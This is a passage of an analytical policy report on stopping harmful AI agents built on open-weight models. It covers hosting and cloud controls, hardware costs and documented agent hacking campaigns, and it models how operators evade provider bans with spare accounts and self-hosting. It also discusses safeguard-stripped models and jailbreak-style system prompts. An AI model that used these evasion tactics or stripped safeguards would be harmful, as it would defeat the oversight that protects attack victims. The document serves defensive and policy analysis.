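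### Whether obsolescence amounts to a slow recall

An optimist could reply that recall matters little because models become obsolete quickly. Hardly anyone wants a language model from 2023 for serious work. If better models make an old one worthless within a couple of years, people will abandon it, including those who would have ignored a request to delete it. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers replace a withdrawn model with a safer version so that the harmful one becomes obsolete sooner, which is roughly what happened with VibeVoice.

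Much of this is true, but it is a very slow kind of recall. If downloads of a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b halved every six months, people would still be downloading it about 47,000 times a month after three years.

The argument also works better for some dangers than for others. An agent that finds flaws in software becomes much less useful to attackers once defenders have searched the same software with a stronger model and fixed what they found. Other targets don't improve like this. A cloned voice that can fool someone's grandmother today will probably still fool her in three years, however much speech models improve. A model that can explain how to make a dangerous pathogen also remains a threat, because a newer model's better explanation doesn't make the pathogen any less deadly. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common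 tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The people who make these images need only a generator that is good enough, and nobody can take away the ones they already have.

How much control is regained also depends on what replaces the old model. Attackers who switch to a stronger closed model again depend on a provider that can refuse their requests. If they switch to a stronger open-weight model instead, they are better equipped than before, and the developer can't recall that model either.

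## Who can still stop an agent that runs on open weights

To recall an open-weight model, a developer would have to reach every copy. Stopping one harmful agent is much easier, because the agent runs on particular computers and usually needs websites, mailboxes and network connections that belong to somebody else. Anyone who controls one of these can interrupt the agent, at least for a while, though some operators depend on almost nobody else.

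### An attack from rented processors

In September 2026, the blogger Shrivu Shankar tested what self-hosted agents could do to a person they knew only by name. Shankar downloaded three open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, ran them on rented processors, and connected them to Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. Over five hours, about 100 agents, running about 30 at a time, tried to get into Shankar's own online accounts.

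The agents got into five accounts. Three were on old side projects and hackathon demos that Shankar had built with security holes, and the other two had weak or leaked passwords. The agents also tried 16 times to trick Shankar, for example by booking meetings and replying to forum posts with suspicious links. They found no previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and they did not get into Shankar's main email, password manager or bank. The processors cost $210, or $42 per account.

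This was one target, and most people don't have a collection of abandoned software for agents to break into. But Shankar gave the agents simple instructions and no way to buy anything, so a determined criminal could probably do better.

Shankar doesn't mention any company stepping in, though several could have. Hugging Face supplied the models, a cloud company rented out the processors, Railway provided the agents' accounts for setting up websites, and other companies ran the free email and web services the agents used to contact Shankar. Five hours is little time for a company to receive a complaint and act on it, so the test shows only that an attack this short can be over before anybody notices.

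The table lists who can act against such an agent. The times are rough estimates, counted from when the company or person learns of the problem.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop | How soon | What the operator can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company hosting the model | The requests and the customer's account | The agent's next step | Seconds to minutes | Use another host or rent processors |
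| Cloud company renting out processors | The customer, the bill and the network traffic | Whatever runs on its machines | Minutes | Rent elsewhere and load the model again |
| Download site | Which account or address downloads which model | New downloads, but not running agents | Minutes | Use a saved copy or another site |
| Domain, email, payment and network companies | One website, mailbox, payment or connection | The same | Hours to days | Open a new account elsewhere |
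| Police | Records that companies hand over, and seized machines | The operator | Weeks to years | Nothing after an arrest, but carry on from a country that won't cooperate |
| Intended victim | Activity on its own systems | The attack on itself | Minutes to days | Attack someone else |

### Companies that host open models

A company that hosts an open-weight model has much the same controls over its customers as the provider of a closed model. Attackers use such hosts even when they could run the model themselves.

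In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware called LameHug. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* describes how attackers emailed it to Ukrainian government bodies while posing as a ministry official. The team linked the attacks, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. According to MITRE ATT&CK, LameHug sent requests through Hugging Face to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote one-line Windows commands to collect documents and system information, and the malware ran them and sent the files to the attackers.

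LameHug needed a working Hugging Face key for every request. SentinelOne's *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys* reports that LameHug samples contained 284 different keys, which had appeared in a collection of leaked credentials in 2023. Any that still worked in 2025 had stayed valid for two years after leaking. Carrying many keys lets malware keep working after a few are disabled, but defenders who obtain the samples can extract all the keys and report them to Hugging Face, which can disable them without having seen a single request. Copies of LameHug already on victims' computers could then get no new commands unless the attackers found a way to send them new keys.

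An agent is harder to stop this way when its operator runs the harness, because the operator can replace a revoked key or switch hosts in a minute or two. The host also may not learn who the operator is. Payments leave a trail for investigators, but Fishbein (2026) notes in *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* that some hosts of open models ask only for an email address.

Shankar proposes that governments require hosts to filter requests and offer only models whose safeguards are intact, and compares this to the identity checks that cryptocurrency exchanges must carry out. Such a rule would make attacks more expensive, but they would still be cheap. Shankar estimates that the test, which cost $210, would have cost about $42 on a service that shares its processors among many customers, so an attacker who lost access to such services would pay the higher price. The rule would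 not have affected Shankar's test, which used no host, unless it also covered companies that rent out processors.

### How much hardware the best open models need

Whether an operator can run an agent without renting hardware from anyone depends largely on the size of the model. In early November 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that it ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on how models perform in real users' agent sessions. The model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, but the set changes from token to token, so the processors have to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory.

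Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026). Nvidia's B300, one of its newest data-centre processors, has 288 gigabytes of memory. Six B300s could just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and an agent's history can be very long. A standard machine with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes, which leaves about 740 for that text.

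vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), which explains how to run the previous version with vLLM's software, says that this model, which is the same size, barely fits on one such machine. Eight of the older B200 processors have 1,536 gigabytes between them, about 25 too few for the weights alone, and vLLM gives 16 as the minimum.

On November 12, 2026, Spheron was renting out a machine with eight B300 processors for $53.92 an hour, on the condition that it could take the machine back at any time. Thunder Compute reported that October list prices without that condition ranged from $7.10 to $17.80 per processor per hour, or about $57 to $142 for eight. Running the model for a week costs about $9,100 at Spheron's price, and running it for a month costs about $103,000 at the highest list price.

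Older processors don't make this much cheaper. Hyperstack, another cloud company, ran Kimi K3 on 32 of Nvidia's H100s in July at $64 an hour. Waiting for prices to fall hasn't helped recently either. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median rental price of the newest generation of processors at $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier, although the mix of processors on offer changed in that time.

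A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so a home computer would need 49 of them just to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. An operator could buy a suitable machine, but even the processors for DeepSeek v3, a much smaller model, cost at least $256,000 in early 2025. Someone who wants to use Kimi K3.1 Pro for a few days or weeks will therefore almost certainly rent a machine, and whoever rents it out can switch it off.

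### What a cloud company can do

A cloud company knows the name and payment method a customer gave. It can also see how busy the machine's processors are and which addresses the machine communicates with, but it usually doesn't read the prompts. A machine that runs a model for a criminal looks much like one that runs the same model for a software company, so the cloud company will rarely suspect anything until somebody complains.

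A victim's complaint may reach the company hosting the agent's harness instead of the one hosting its model. The harness and the model can run on different machines, and commands such as port scans and login attempts come from the harness's machine. A victim who traces the attack will find that machine's address and may get the harness shut down. The company renting out the processors that run the model may only ever see text going to and from another of its customer's computers. To find the model, investigators need the harness's hosting company to tell them where the harness sent its requests.

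Once the company renting out the processors cuts the operator off, the operator loses more than a user whose API key stops working. They have to find another machine with enough memory and copy the 1.56-terabyte model onto it, which takes about 21 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Hyperstack's cluster took another 11 minutes from starting its software to answering requests. An operator who already has an account with a second cloud company could be running again in well under an hour. That delay is an inconvenience in a campaign lasting weeks, but it could matter a great deal during a break-in, when the victim can use the pause to lock the intruder out.

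Cloud companies could also check customers before renting to them. Far fewer customers rent eight B300s than rent ordinary web servers, so asking each of them for identification is more practical. As with identity checks on an API, a thief could still use a verified company's account.

### Small models escape the landlord

A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 7 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It fits on an ordinary gaming computer, and when someone runs it on their own machine, there is no host or cloud company to complain to.

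PromptLock, ransomware that the security company ESET discovered in August 2025, used a model of roughly this size. ESET found that it ran OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b locally to write the code for searching, copying and encrypting files. ESET had not seen it in any real attack. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, researchers at New York University had built it to show that a language model could carry out a whole attack.

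PromptLock used a local model, so it needed no provider. LameHug, the one of the two that attackers actually used, relied on a hosted model and stopped working if its keys did. But ransomware like PromptLock needs a computer that can run a model of more than 10 gigabytes. If that is the victim's computer, it will often be too weak, and a large download or a busy graphics card may reveal the attack. If it is the attacker's own server, the victim can cut the connection to it. PromptLock therefore shows that ransomware can work without a hosted model, but it is little evidence of how well this would work against real victims.

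SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the security company Censys, gives an idea of how many machines run open models outside any provider's control. Over 293 days, the two companies scanned the internet for computers that ran Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models, and accepted requests from strangers. They found 175,108 in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. The models were mostly small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the storage formats the researchers recorded used four bits per parameter. Nearly half of the computers offered models that could call tools, as an agent needs to.

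About 32% of the computers were with large cloud companies, which can disable a machine or cut off its network connection. Another 32% were on telecom and home networks, where usually only the owner can switch the machine off. An internet provider could disconnect the household, but that is drastic and would not stop a model from running offline. The researchers couldn't classify 16% to 19% of the computers, depending on the method, and it would be hard to work out whom to ask to shut those down.

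At least 201 computers used standard instructions that tell the model to ignore its safety limits. According to a Reuters report on the study, carried by Newsmax, the researchers could read the system prompts (the standing instructions an owner gives a model) of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. That is about 2% of all the models they observed. Nobody knows whether the prompts they could not read are similar.

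These figures don't measure how many criminals run their own agents. A prompt that could enable harm is not proof of a crime, and the study found only computers that were open to the public, many of them probably by mistake. The scan would miss a careful criminal, who would not leave a model open to strangers. Attackers can also hijack the models on these open computers instead of renting processors.

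An operator who runs a small model to avoid renting hardware gives up some capability, because small models are the weakest. Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk of misuse of the largest open models comes mostly from people with plenty of money and expertise, because others can't easily run them. But a small model is good enough for many scams, so the hardware constraint offers little protection against those.

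### Download sites

A site such as Hugging Face can remove a model in minutes, but this doesn't affect an agent that is already running, because the agent uses its own copy. Past withdrawals also showed that someone determined to get the model can still find a copy elsewhere.

Sites may have more effect by removing versions whose safeguards have been stripped out. Tse and colleagues point out that unskilled users don't need to modify a model themselves, because a skilled team can do it once and publish the result. For example, one of the three models in Shankar's test was derived from GLM-5.3, which the Chinese developer Z.AI had released with unusual care in the summer of 2026. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. By September, a version without safeguards was freely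 available on Hugging Face. If Hugging Face removed such versions promptly, an unskilled attacker would have to search longer or learn to make one.

This requires the site to recognise them. Labels help when uploaders are open about what they have done, but an uploader can leave the label off. Tse and colleagues also report that usage restrictions often disappear when somebody uploads a modified version of a model, so the site may have no clear rule to enforce.

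Tse and colleagues suggest that download and hosting platforms take over the identity checks and monitoring that a developer can no longer do. A download site would have to record who downloaded which model. The record could help the police after an attack, but it would include tens of thousands of innocent people for each attacker and miss anyone who got the file from a friend.

Removing weights from download sites matters more when a cloud company shuts down the operator's machine at the same time, because the operator loses the copy on it and must get the weights again. But the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro fit on a single two-terabyte disk, so an operator who expects a shutdown can keep a spare copy. Running a large model costs much more than storing it, so cutting off access to processors is a better intervention than removing files.

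### How far national law reaches

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the United States should test open-weight models for dangerous abilities and ban those that fail. Some people say a ban would be impossible to enforce. MacCarthy replies that attackers would have to download the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these companies. A ban would leave some copies in circulation, as bans on guns and child sexual abuse material do, but ordinary companies would avoid them.

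MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication. Peng thinks a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans and that criminals abroad would still download the model.

MacCarthy and Peng are both partly right, depending largely on the size of the model. MacCarthy's claim that attackers would have to use a platform or a cloud is false for a small model, which can run on a home computer. It is much closer to the truth for Kimi K3.1 Pro, since few criminals own the hardware to run it. Peng's argument covers copying the weights but not the difficulty of running them. Even so, attackers could rent the hardware from a foreign cloud company. According to Reuters, about 20% of the computers in the SentinelOne and Censys study were in the United States and 30% in China. Large models may be distributed quite differently, but these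 shares suggest that much of the hardware is outside any one country's reach.

MacCarthy accepts that foreign facilities are the real gap and wants the United States and China to close it together, noting that their police already cooperate against online scam centres and networks that share child abuse material. Such cooperation could work against fraudsters, whom both governments want to stop, but it is unlikely to work against espionage. Russia has no reason to help Ukraine find whoever sent LameHug, and China has no reason to help find the espionage group Vapor Panda.

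### Domain, email, payment and network companies

An agent that deceives people needs a way to reach them. The agents in Shankar's test mostly used free email and free website services, even though Shankar had given them hosting accounts. After a complaint, the email services could have closed a mailbox and the website services could have deleted a page.

These companies can also stop actions that an agent set up before somebody switched off its model. When Shankar turned off the processors, deceptive messages kept arriving because some agents had scheduled them in advance. By then a cloud company had no agent left to stop, and only the services delivering the messages could have blocked them.

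An agent can replace a closed page or mailbox faster than a person can review the complaint about it. If a review takes a day and the agent needs five minutes to open a new account, the agent loses less than half a percent of its time. Closing related accounts together works better, as it does with account farms. A company may also decline to act, as Cloudflare did over one of Poison Claude's web addresses.

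Payment companies can refuse the card that pays for the processors, and they can hold the money that victims send. Holding the money may hurt fraudsters more, because a scam is pointless if they can't collect. But it doesn't affect a spy, who wants documents, or someone who wants to cause damage.

### The police

Of those on the list, only the police can stop the operator rather than one of the operator's machines or accounts. They can follow the payments, seize the computers and order a cloud company to say who rented a server. If they arrest the right person, the spare copies of the model no longer matter unless accomplices have them.

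Criminal investigations commonly take months, while an agent may need only an hour to carry out an attack. An arrest can therefore prevent someone's later attacks but rarely the one that led to it. The police also need the suspect to be in a country whose courts will cooperate, and members of a state's hacking group can avoid arrest by staying in their own country.

No provider keeps a log of a self-hosted agent's requests, so an investigator can learn less from it than from an agent on an API. But if the police seize the operator's machine before the operator wipes it, they may find the complete history, including reasoning that a provider of a closed model would have kept encrypted.

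### The intended victims

A victim can close the security hole, block the connection and change the stolen passwords, as Hugging Face did against OpenAI's agents. The victim doesn't need to know which model is attacking, who runs it or what country it is in.

A victim's defences protect only that victim, so an operator can move on to the next target. At $42 per account, an attacker can afford many failures. Shankar expects criminals to point such agents at every employee of a company to find the least careful one. Attacking a company with 500 employees would cost about $105,000 at the price of Shankar's full test, but Shankar thinks prices will fall by more than 80% within a year.

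Taking Shankar's forgotten side projects offline would have prevented three of the five successful break-ins, and long, random passwords would probably have prevented the other two. Shankar also received more than a dozen unrequested password-reset emails during the test, which would have warned an attentive person that something was wrong. None of this would have kept the agents from finding Shankar's phone number and home address, which they pieced together from people-search websites and the social media profiles of people Shankar knows.

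## What an unlimited budget changes

Suppose an agent's goal is to get into as many companies' systems as possible and keep access. It has a browser, a command line and an unlimited budget. It could run on a closed model through the developer's API, or on an open-weight model that its operator hosts.

A single agent can't spend very much on running its own model. If each step takes ten seconds and costs three cents, a year on Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $95,000. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro for a year on eight B300 processors costs about $470,000 at Spheron's price, even if no other agent shares the machine. A government could easily pay either bill. The rest of an unlimited budget would pay for more accounts, more copies of the agent and people to help it.

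Money also matters less in hacking than it used to. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (2026) describes tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular in which agents completed sophisticated hacking challenges for under $50 in model costs. Hiring people to do the same work would typically cost close to $100,000. Rich operators could always afford that, so cheap agents help poorer operators more.

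### On a closed API

An unlimited budget covers the price of tokens, but whether it also raises an account's limits depends on the provider. At OpenAI, a customer who has bought $500 of credits in total can spend up to $200,000 a month. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, no deposit or purchase moves a customer to a higher tier. Customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, or negotiate with the sales team. An operator who wants to avoid the sales team can open more accounts instead. One agent uses about $7,800 of tokens a month, so 16 accounts with a $500 monthly cap would be enough.

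Each of those accounts may need to pass an identity check. The operator can pay people to use their own passports, or register companies. But everyone the operator hires could talk to the police, and the payments leave records, so even an unlimited budget doesn't guarantee that the operator stays hidden.

Money is less help in avoiding detection. The operator can divide the work among many accounts and slow each one down so that it looks more ordinary. But outsiders don't know exactly what triggers a ban, so the operator has to find out by losing accounts. Running more copies of the agent also gives the provider more traffic to search for patterns.

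An anonymous operator can't buy access at any price to a model that its developer offers only to vetted customers, but could bribe someone at a vetted company or buy a stolen login. Outsiders got into Mythos in roughly this way, but GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model failed.

### On the operator's own hardware

For a self-hosted agent, money mainly buys a bigger model. The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say* reports that TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, found that Chinese hackers like DeepSeek's models because they are cheap to run and have weak safeguards against hacking. TeamT5 had not recorded any attack that used Kimi K3, a more powerful model, and believes it is too expensive for hackers. An operator with no budget limit could rent the hardware to run its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, or buy the hardware and avoid depending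 on a cloud company.

A thousand machines with eight B300s each would be much harder to get than one. They would rent for about $1.3 million a day at Spheron's price. A cloud company may not have 8,000 of its newest processors free, and it would probably want to know a lot about anyone who asked for them. The operator could split the order among many companies, but each could refuse or switch the machines off later.

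The operator also can't buy better open weights than the best that developers have published. The operator could pay to train a published model further for hacking, but that takes time and skilled people.

### How much of the time a closed agent runs

If the provider takes an average of D days to detect an agent and cut it off, and the operator then takes an average of R days to regain access, the agent is active for D/(D + R) of the time. As an illustration, the agent is active 91% of the time if D is 21 and R is 2, but only 12.5% of the time if D is 1 and R is 7.

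The operator can't tell from the active share whether a particular job will finish before a ban. If the provider is equally likely to detect the agent in every hour that it runs, a job that takes time T finishes before a ban with probability e^(−T/D). The table shows this probability for a 23-hour job and a five-day job.

| Average time to detection (D) | Re-entry delay (R) | Active share | 23-hour job finishes before a ban | Five-day job finishes before a ban |
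|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 2 days | 91% | 95.5% | 79% |
| 1 day | 7 days | 12.5% | 38% | 0.7% |
| 12 hours | 7 days | 6.7% | 15% | Under 0.01% |
| 12 hours | 5 minutes | 99.3% | 15% | Under 0.01% |

The last two rows differ only in how quickly the operator regains access, which the operator can speed up by spending money. With spare accounts ready, the agent runs over 99% of the time even though the provider catches it about twice a day.

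How much those bans help depends on whether the operator can resume the job afterward. An operator who still has the log can continue from the last step, so with a five-minute delay, a 23-hour job would take about ten minutes longer on average. With a seven-day delay, it would take about two weeks. But if the victim notices the agent during the delay and locks it out, the agent may have to start again.

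### Twenty accounts at once

Suppose the operator runs a copy of the agent on each of 20 accounts, with a detection time of one day and a re-entry delay of seven days. Each account is active one day in eight, or 12.5% of the time. If the provider detects them independently, the chance that all 20 are down at a given moment is 0.875 to the 20th power, or about 7%, so at least one is active about 93% of the time. On average, 2.5 accounts are active.

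This works only if the provider can't connect the accounts. If detecting one exposes the rest, the provider shuts them all down together. With 20 accounts, each as likely to be detected as before, the first detection comes after 1.2 hours on average. All 20 agents run at once, but for only 0.7% of the time, so together they do about as much work as one agent on one account.

An operator could instead use one account at a time and keep the rest idle. Under the same assumptions, an operator with 20 accounts who starts replacing each one as soon as the provider bans it would almost never run out. The provider would have to find the idle accounts by how they were opened or paid for, because they would send no harmful requests. Alibaba used a second pool of accounts in much this way after Anthropic closed the first, although the second pool may not have been idle.

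### When a self-hosted agent does more damage

We assume for now that a self-hosted agent is always active. It then does more damage than the closed agent if its harm per day exceeds the closed agent's harm per active day multiplied by the share of days the closed agent is active.

A self-hosted agent that does 80% as much harm per day as a closed agent causes less damage overall if the closed agent is active 91% of the time. If the closed agent is active only 12.5% of the time, the self-hosted agent causes more damage once it is more than 12.5% as harmful per day. This threshold rises above 99% if money cuts the closed agent's re-entry delay to five minutes. A rich operator therefore has little reason to accept a weaker open model unless the provider gets good at finding connected accounts.

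The operator can also use both models, switching to the self-hosted one whenever the closed one is unavailable. Suppose the self-hosted agent does half as much harm per day as the closed agent, and the closed agent is active 12.5% of the time. Using both then causes 56% as much damage as uninterrupted access to the closed model would, compared with 50% for the self-hosted agent alone. The bans prevent 44% of the damage, instead of the 87.5% they would prevent if the operator had only the closed model. This is one of the larger advantages of having a large budget, because an operator with little money might not be able to keep a second model ready.

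### The campaign that NorForge found

A campaign from autumn 2026 provides real numbers to compare with these. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for unprotected control panels of Cairn, an open-source platform that divides a problem among several AI agents. Starting around October 2, Fagerland found about two dozen panels that people were using for malicious activity, and could watch the attacks as they happened.

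The busiest operator started on September 25. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, the operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and had got into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. *Hackers Use AI Agents To Make Over 1,200 Break-In Attempts* mentions one project that ran for over five days.

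The victims included the farm equipment maker Deere and the appliance company SharkNinja. Deere found no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support material. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the operator took, if any. Fagerland thought the aim was to keep access to the shops and their payment systems for later, so much of the intended harm may not have happened yet.

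Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in. Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* notes that NorForge had no usage data and that the estimate leaves out the operation's other costs. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, a fairly ordinary criminal could afford it.

It is uncertain which model did the work. The panels listed a component named "claudecode_deepseek-v4.1-flash". According to *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), Fagerland takes this to mean Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, combined with the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Reuters described a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code, which leaves open whether a Claude model was also involved. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* says the combination is very difficult to determine.

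If Anthropic supplied only the harness, it would have had no model requests to refuse. DeepSeek could have refused requests to its own API, but the operator didn't need that API, because the weights have been public since September 10, as Doets (2026) reports in *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. Self-hosting this model takes much less memory than self-hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro because it has about a quarter as many parameters, counting those in the separate memory component that vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* describes.

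The estimated price fits a DeepSeek model better than a Claude one. At the off-peak DeepSeek rates Doets gives, 23 hours of steps cost about $5 before any charge for rereading the agent's history. The same steps on Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $250 with that charge included. But Fagerland had no usage data and presumably assumed which model the agents used, so the estimate is weak evidence for that assumption.

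### What the campaign says about the calculation

Suppose each of the 100 successful jobs had run on its own account with a closed provider, and that a ban would have ended the job for good. About 96 would have finished if detection took 21 days on average, compared with about 15 if it took 12 hours. Under these assumptions, faster detection could have prevented most of the break-ins.

A ban might not have ended the job. Cairn's panels had controls for restarting old projects, so an operator with a new key might have been able to continue. If so, the number of break-ins within three weeks would have depended mostly on how quickly the operator could get new keys.

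The campaign does not test the detection and re-entry figures, because no published account mentions a ban and nobody has established which company, if any, served the model. Fagerland found the operator about a week after the attacks began, but only because the panels were open to anyone.

Rate limits might have made little difference. TechRadar applies the 23-hour figure to failed attempts as well, while Reuters applies it only to successful ones. If TechRadar is right, about 55 attempts were running at any one time, and if one agent worked on each, the rate limits on Anthropic's lowest standard tier would have been high enough for all of them. That tier's spending cap would have been a much bigger obstacle. Running 1,200 such attempts on Opus 5.5 would have cost about $300,000, which an unlimited budget would cover.

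### Harms that take hours and harms that take months

Most of the documented attacks by agents are short. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes another group that used Cairn, this time with GLM 5.2 and two DeepSeek models. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the group ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained unauthorised access to, or took data from, 10 of them. One was an American teachers' union, where the agents reached more than a million member records. The operations each took between 20 minutes and just over 50 hours.

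A provider that takes three weeks to detect such an agent will almost never stop an individual operation. A provider that takes 12 hours would still miss nearly all 20-minute operations, but would have about a 98% chance of interrupting a 50-hour operation. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which agents took over 85 accounts and stole more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. A provider with an average detection time of one day would have had a 98% chance of interrupting that attack, although the agents would probably have taken over some of the accounts by then.

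Other harms take months, such as running a fraud that depends on a victim's trust or searching software for unknown flaws. Almost any detection system would catch an agent several times during such a project. Ninety days of work takes about 99 days if D is 21 days and R is two, but nearly two years if D is one day and R is seven. A search for flaws can resume after each gap, so the bans mainly give defenders more time to find the flaws first. But a romance-scam agent that stops answering for a week may lose its victims.

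On long projects, the delay in regaining access after a ban matters about as much as the time the provider takes to detect the agent, and a rich operator can shorten that delay. Neither matters much for an attack that takes 20 minutes, because the agent will probably finish before it is banned. Money makes the most difference for work that takes days or longer and that the agent can resume.

### Which assumptions fail

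The calculation treats harm as proportional to the time an agent is active, which is often wrong. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes a hacker whose DeepSeek agent chose its own targets and attacked them without further instructions. All of the agent's attacks failed, although three of the hacker's manual attacks succeeded. Running that agent around the clock would have produced many more attempts but possibly no harm.

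When an attack succeeds, nearly all of the harm can come at the end. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes an attack on a university in East Asia that Amazon's security team studied. The agents spent about 16 hours on one server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations, all without success. Then they found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program, and about 11 minutes after they began exploring it, they could write files on the server. If a provider had banned the agents an hour before that, it would have prevented the break-in, but a ban an hour after it would have prevented only what they did next.

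The real detection rate isn't constant either. The failed attempts at the university were probably easier to notice than the 11 minutes that succeeded. Detection also comes in bursts, because a provider that notices one account starts looking for others, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. An agent that has gone unnoticed for months may be unusually well hidden, so its chance of avoiding detection for another day could be better than a new agent's.

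Using the average length of a job also makes fast detection look more effective than it would be, because short jobs get through more often than the average suggests. Suppose half of the successful break-ins in NorForge's campaign took six hours and half took 40, for an average of 23. With a 12-hour detection time, about 32 of the 100 would finish before a ban, instead of the 15 that the average implies. Operators could also respond to faster detection by choosing targets that take less time.

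A thousand agents won't do a thousand times the harm of one, because they run out of weak targets. The NorForge operator had already tried more than 1,200 sites for about $5,000. A larger budget could pay for a stronger model or for more attempts on the sites that weren't breached, but those sites are likely to be harder to break into than the first hundred.

A self-hosted agent isn't always active, because a cloud company can switch off a rented machine. If that happened once a month and the operator needed an hour to move, the agent would still be running more than 99.8% of the time. A more important omission is that a closed provider can also warn the targets it finds in its logs. Once a victim acts on a warning, the agent's earlier activity does less harm, and the operator's money can't reverse that.

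## How far open models trail closed ones, and why it matters

The strongest models are closed, and no amount of money will get an attacker better open weights than developers have published. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a stronger agent that a provider can cut off and a weaker one that no provider can. The further open models trail closed ones, the more capability the attacker gives up by choosing the weaker agent. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag in months.

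Researchers can measure an open model's lag at release by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Progress Index, a scale that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scores 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

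The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, and it was 93 days behind. Figures taken at release therefore make open models look more current than they are on an average day. These figures also vary a lot. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 175.

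Time horizons give a better idea than a lag in months of how much less an agent can do with an open model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizon data to estimate that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model's horizon is then 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as the best open model's. When closed models can manage 12-hour tasks, open ones can manage tasks of about seven hours.

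If closed models doubled their horizon every three months instead, the same lag would make their horizon almost 2.8 times as long as that of open models. A constant lag in months therefore leaves an attacker who relies on open models further behind in capability when progress is fast.

### The measurements of 2026

Several groups have measured the lag on other tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, has an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks, and another index for hacking. Barry used the hacking index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* covers hacking tasks rated by how long they take human experts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning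 about photos of half-built furniture.

| Test | Open models | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release | Raschka |
| General ability | The best ones from January to May 2026 | Four months on average | Epoch AI |
| Long tasks | The best ones up to September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Furniture assembly | The best ones in September 2026 | About seven months | Epoch AI |
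| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Four months | AISI |
| Long simulated break-ins | GLM-5.2 | Just under seven months | AISI |
| Hacking tasks timed by experts | GLM-5 | 5.7 months | *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* |
| Hacking in general | GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months | Barry |

The estimates differ partly because researchers define catching up differently. Epoch AI treats an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one is significantly better. If it required the open model to score higher, its estimate of the lag would rise from four months to six. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models.

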